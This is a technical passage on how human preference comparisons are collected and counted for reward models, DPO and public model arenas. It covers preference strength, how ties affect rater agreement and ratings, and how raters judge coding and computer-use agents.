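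*AlpacaFarm* (2023) included some pairs of outputs that differed only in punctuation, and instructed raters to mark one as "slightly better" or "slightly worse". About 18% of the raters' judgments were slight preferences. The researchers then treated these like any other preference, so a choice based on punctuation could count as much in training as a choice between a right and a wrong answer.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) deliberately leaves out the "equal" option to discourage neutral ratings and make raters look harder for small differences. Its scale has six levels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus "Neither response is valid" for pairs too bad to compare. There is some evidence that raters did find small differences. The same raters had also scored each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and in 45.5%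 of the pairs with equal scores they still showed a consistent preference.

The data still contained ties. The researchers gave the six levels values from −3 to 3, skipping zero, then averaged three raters' answers and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two raters slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the average is −0.33, which rounds to zero and counts as no preference. The researchers removed the pairs with the widest disagreement from the training data, then also removed the 22% of remaining pairs that had rounded to zero.

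A developer who collects strengths must also decide how to use them. For *Llama 2*, Meta required a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, using a margin like the one in the Rao-Kupper model. This improved the helpfulness model, but Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength, so that a "much better" answer counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Their reward model scored 92.7 on a standard test, while the models trained with the margin and with the ordinary loss both scored 91.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers most often ignore strength and use only which answer won.

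Raters don't all use the same scale in the same way, which is one reason for caution. In the 2025 data, raters' averaged answers clustered around "better" on either side for general, science and coding questions, but around zero for questions in other languages. One company supplied the raters for the first group of questions and another company supplied those for the second. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the first company had trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give strong judgements. Another possible explanation is that the prompts in other languages were easier.

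Preference strength also helps only a little in predicting other raters' answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) set aside one rater's answer to each pair in the same data and found that strong preferences among the remaining raters predicted it only 3.65 percentage points better than weak ones. The test covered only pairs on which the remaining raters agreed with each other, which left less disagreement to predict.

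### How often raters agree

Published agreement figures for text range from under 50% to over 80%, and much of that range comes from how researchers count ties. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models to 80 two-part questions, with a tie allowed. On the first part, two raters agreed 63% of the time when ties were included and 81% of the time when the researchers counted only votes for a winner. On the second part, the figures were 67% and 82%.

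Agreement rose from 63% to 81% when the 242 comparisons with at least one tie were excluded. Raters matched on about 454 of all 721 comparisons and about 388 of the 479 without ties, so they matched on only about 66 of the 242 with a tie, or 27%. They agreed fairly well about which answer was better but poorly about when to call a tie, as crowdworkers had in the 2021 study.

To see how much the counting rule matters, suppose two raters each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same winner in 50 pairs and opposite winners in 10. In 30 pairs, one answers "tie" and the other picks a winner. In the remaining 10, both answer "tie".

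| Counting rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers must match exactly | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% |
| No tie button, and undecided raters guess | (50 + 15 + 5) / 100 | 70% |
| A tie against a winner is half a match | (50 + 10 + 15) / 100 | 75% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 50 / 60 | 83% |
| Anything but opposite winners is a match | 90 / 100 | 90% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. Dropping ties raises agreement from 60% to 83% because the raters agree on only 10 of the 40 pairs where at least one of them answered "tie". Dropping ties can also lower agreement. If both raters answered "tie" to 80 pairs, chose the same winner in 10 and opposite winners in 10, agreement would fall from 90% to 50%.

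Offering "equal" as a third answer also lowers chance agreement. Two people who pick at random match half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares AI judges with each other, warns that large differences in how often judges call ties affect both raw agreement and kappa.

Agreement rates in later studies also depend on how ties are counted. In *TaP* (2025), people compared answers to 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreement approached 80%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two raters gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one of them called a tie. Dropping ties would give agreement of at most 81%, which is close to the 2023 result. The experts in *GDPval* could also call two pieces of work equally good. They agreed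 71% of the time, but the paper's main text doesn't specify how ties were counted, so this figure is hard to compare with the others.

Discarding raters' answers can raise agreement more than discarding ties does. The raw answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a kappa of 0.489, measured with a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. After the researchers kept only the three most similar answers to each pair and removed pairs on which even those three were far apart, kappa rose to 0.843. Removing pairs whose answers averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The 2025 data had a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering.

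Kappa computed from only the three most similar answers is a poor measure of how well raters agree. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers. At least three must match, so the three most similar answers always agree perfectly, and kappa is 1. The effect was weaker for Nvidia, because its raters chose among six levels and there were often fewer than five raters, but the unfiltered kappa of 0.489 is still the better guide to how hard the task was. The filtering may well improve the training data, which was its purpose.

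Some of the disagreement comes from people who firmly want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at 10,000 pairs of answers in the MultiPref dataset, whose raters marked each preference as slight or significant. In about 39% of the pairs, raters disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had a significant preference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps such disagreement in the training data by recording the share of votes for an answer, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. For example, two votes for A, one for B and one tie become a 62.5% preference for A.

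Very few studies repeat a comparison with the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does, but for only 75 comparisons. Participants preferred the same answer again in 68% of them. The rates reported earlier for strong and slight preferences correspond to 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, which together make up all 75. The 68% therefore covers only pairs for which participants had originally preferred one answer, and it can't show whether people who answer "equal" would do so again. With so few comparisons, even the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

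### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. It starts from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this training, and treats any change in how likely the model is to write a text as a reward for that text. Write $\pi(A)$ for the probability that the model being trained gives to text A, and $\pi_0(A)$ for the reference model's probability. The gap in implied reward between two answers is

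$$d = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model itself to reduce the loss. For example, let $\beta$ be 0.5, and suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The gap is then $0.5 \times (\log 2 + \log 2)$, or 0.69, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is two thirds.

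A tie means that $d$ should be zero, so the ratio between the two probabilities should stay as it was in the reference model. If the reference model was ten times as likely to write A as B, the trained model should be too, rather than equally likely to write either. Ties therefore keep the model near its starting point, which developers often want.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two translation tasks and a summarization task. For translation, the model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the researchers trained a model on all the pairs and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied.

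Performance got worse on all three tasks when the tied pairs were added to ordinary DPO, with one text in each pair labelled the winner even though it was barely better. This supports the common practice of discarding close pairs. The model also stayed closer to the reference model. When the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model replaced the Bradley-Terry formula and the tied pairs were labelled as ties, performance recovered to about the level of training on clear pairs alone, and the model still stayed closer to the reference model.

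The clearest benefit was in telling ties from clear preferences. The table shows the results of using the Rao-Kupper formula to classify new translation pairs, half of which were ties and half of which had a clear preference.

| Training method | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Spread of reward gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
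| DPO, tied pairs added with a winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, tied pairs added as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The spread is a standard deviation. A gap of 13 means near-certainty that one text is better, so a model trained only on clear pairs often produces extreme preferences between translations of almost equal quality. Similar false differences appeared between failed attempts when simulated robots learned without ties.

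No human answered "equal" in any of these experiments. The ties were always close in quality according to an automatic score, so they correspond to a rater who sees two texts as equal, not to one who is torn or can't check the facts. The main experiments also leave out DPO with half-and-half labels. Some of the improvement may come from no longer naming a winner, which doesn't require a new formula.

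### What a draw means in a public arena

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena and similar websites, where visitors can vote for either model's answer, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The websites use the votes to rank the models publicly, and the usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good. Suppose two models are rated 1,200 and 1,000 on the Elo scale used in chess, and a single result can move a rating by at most 10 points. The higher-rated model has an expected score of 0.76 and a draw counts as 0.5, so a draw lowers its rating by 2.6 points and raises the other model's by 2.6.

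Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a draw often reflects the prompt rather than equal ability in the models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. The researchers went through three sets of votes chronologically, 160,000 in all, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Between 30% and 40% of the results were draws. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted every result, including draws.

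Leaving out draws improved predictions slightly with all four rating systems. The relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry and less for the other two. On votes about models that search the web, for example, Bradley-Terry predictions rose from 46.3% correct to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from removing draws specifically.

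Tang and colleagues also had a language model rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes are normally draws, either rating would raise the share to nearly half. Other levels of difficulty made no significant difference. The gap between the two models' ratings also had little effect, although draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs.

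That last finding is hard to reconcile with the analysis in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found ties nearly twice as common between closely matched models as between typical pairs. The two studies may count different things as ties. Tang and colleagues use a single category for draws, and it is so large that it probably includes "both are bad", an answer that depends more on the prompt and the raters' standards than on which model is stronger.

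Ties can distort an arena's ratings of models, because a draw on an easy prompt may not reflect how the models would do on a hard one. That is not a reason to drop ties when training a reward model, which scores answers to a particular prompt. If two answers to "What is the capital of France?" both correctly say Paris, the reward model should learn to give them equal rewards.

### Comparing agents that code, browse or use computers

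A language model can also work as an agent, for example by searching the web, writing programs or operating a desktop for many minutes. The designer then has to decide how much of this work to show raters. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena in which two agents carry out a user's task at the same time on identical virtual computers. Judges see replays of both runs as well as both results, and can choose a side, declare a tie, call both unacceptable or abstain. This set of answers is one of the most complete on offer, because it separates a tie from a shared failure and from a judge who can't tell. But Kovuru and Jannu make the arena themselves, and all the numbers in their paper are illustrations or simulations, so the paper proposes a query design but doesn't test it.

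Other projects mostly show raters the outcome. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), voters play two browser games that coding agents built for the same task. In *DSArena* (2026), users compare two complete analyses of their own data, which helps because they know what they wanted. The site also records the reasons for their votes. The two raters in *PersonaCUABench* (2026) each scored 990 computer-use results from 1 to 5, after seeing the conversation, the final answer, and the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs. A rater who sees only this won't notice that an agent deleted a file along the way. A full replay might reveal the deletion, if the rater is still paying attention when it appears.

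A third option is to compare one step at a time. To teach Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine, Meta had raters choose between two possible next messages from the model. The conversation then continued from the chosen message to the next comparison. If both messages had major problems, the rater corrected one of them instead. Each query is short, and the answer applies to a specific step rather than the whole record. But the rater has to judge a search before seeing its results, much as raters of very short clips have to guess what happens next.

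Arenas for agents also treat bad pairs differently than training datasets do. Among 2,508 votes on three-dimensional objects that AI models had built by writing code, *3DCodeBench* (2026) reports 192 ties and 199 votes for "both bad". It gives each side half a win in both cases, as does *3D GameDev Arena*, which discards only skipped comparisons. Nvidia's researchers removed every pair that a rater had called invalid. Giving each side half a win does not harm a ranking of systems against one another, but in training it would hide that both results were failures, so a designer should at least store ties and "both bad" votes separately.

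Raters agree far more when they check specific requirements than when they compare whole pieces of work. In *MKA* (2026), experts decided whether an agent's work passed or failed objective criteria, such as whether a computed value was right, and pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time. Chance would have given about 58%. In *GDPval*, experts compared whole pieces of work and agreed 71% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and raters. A checklist also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, including most matters of taste. A designer could use a checklist for facts that an expert can check and have raters compare whole pieces of work for the rest.

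There is little evidence on how to word and lay out these queries. Most of the papers on agents aim to rank systems, and they use one format throughout. It is hard to find an experiment that shows people the same agent runs with and without a replay, or with and without a tie button, and measures what changes. Even a small experiment would show how often a replay changes the verdict and whether it is worth the extra time. For example, 50 raters could each judge 10 pairs of runs, half from the results alone and half with the replays as well.
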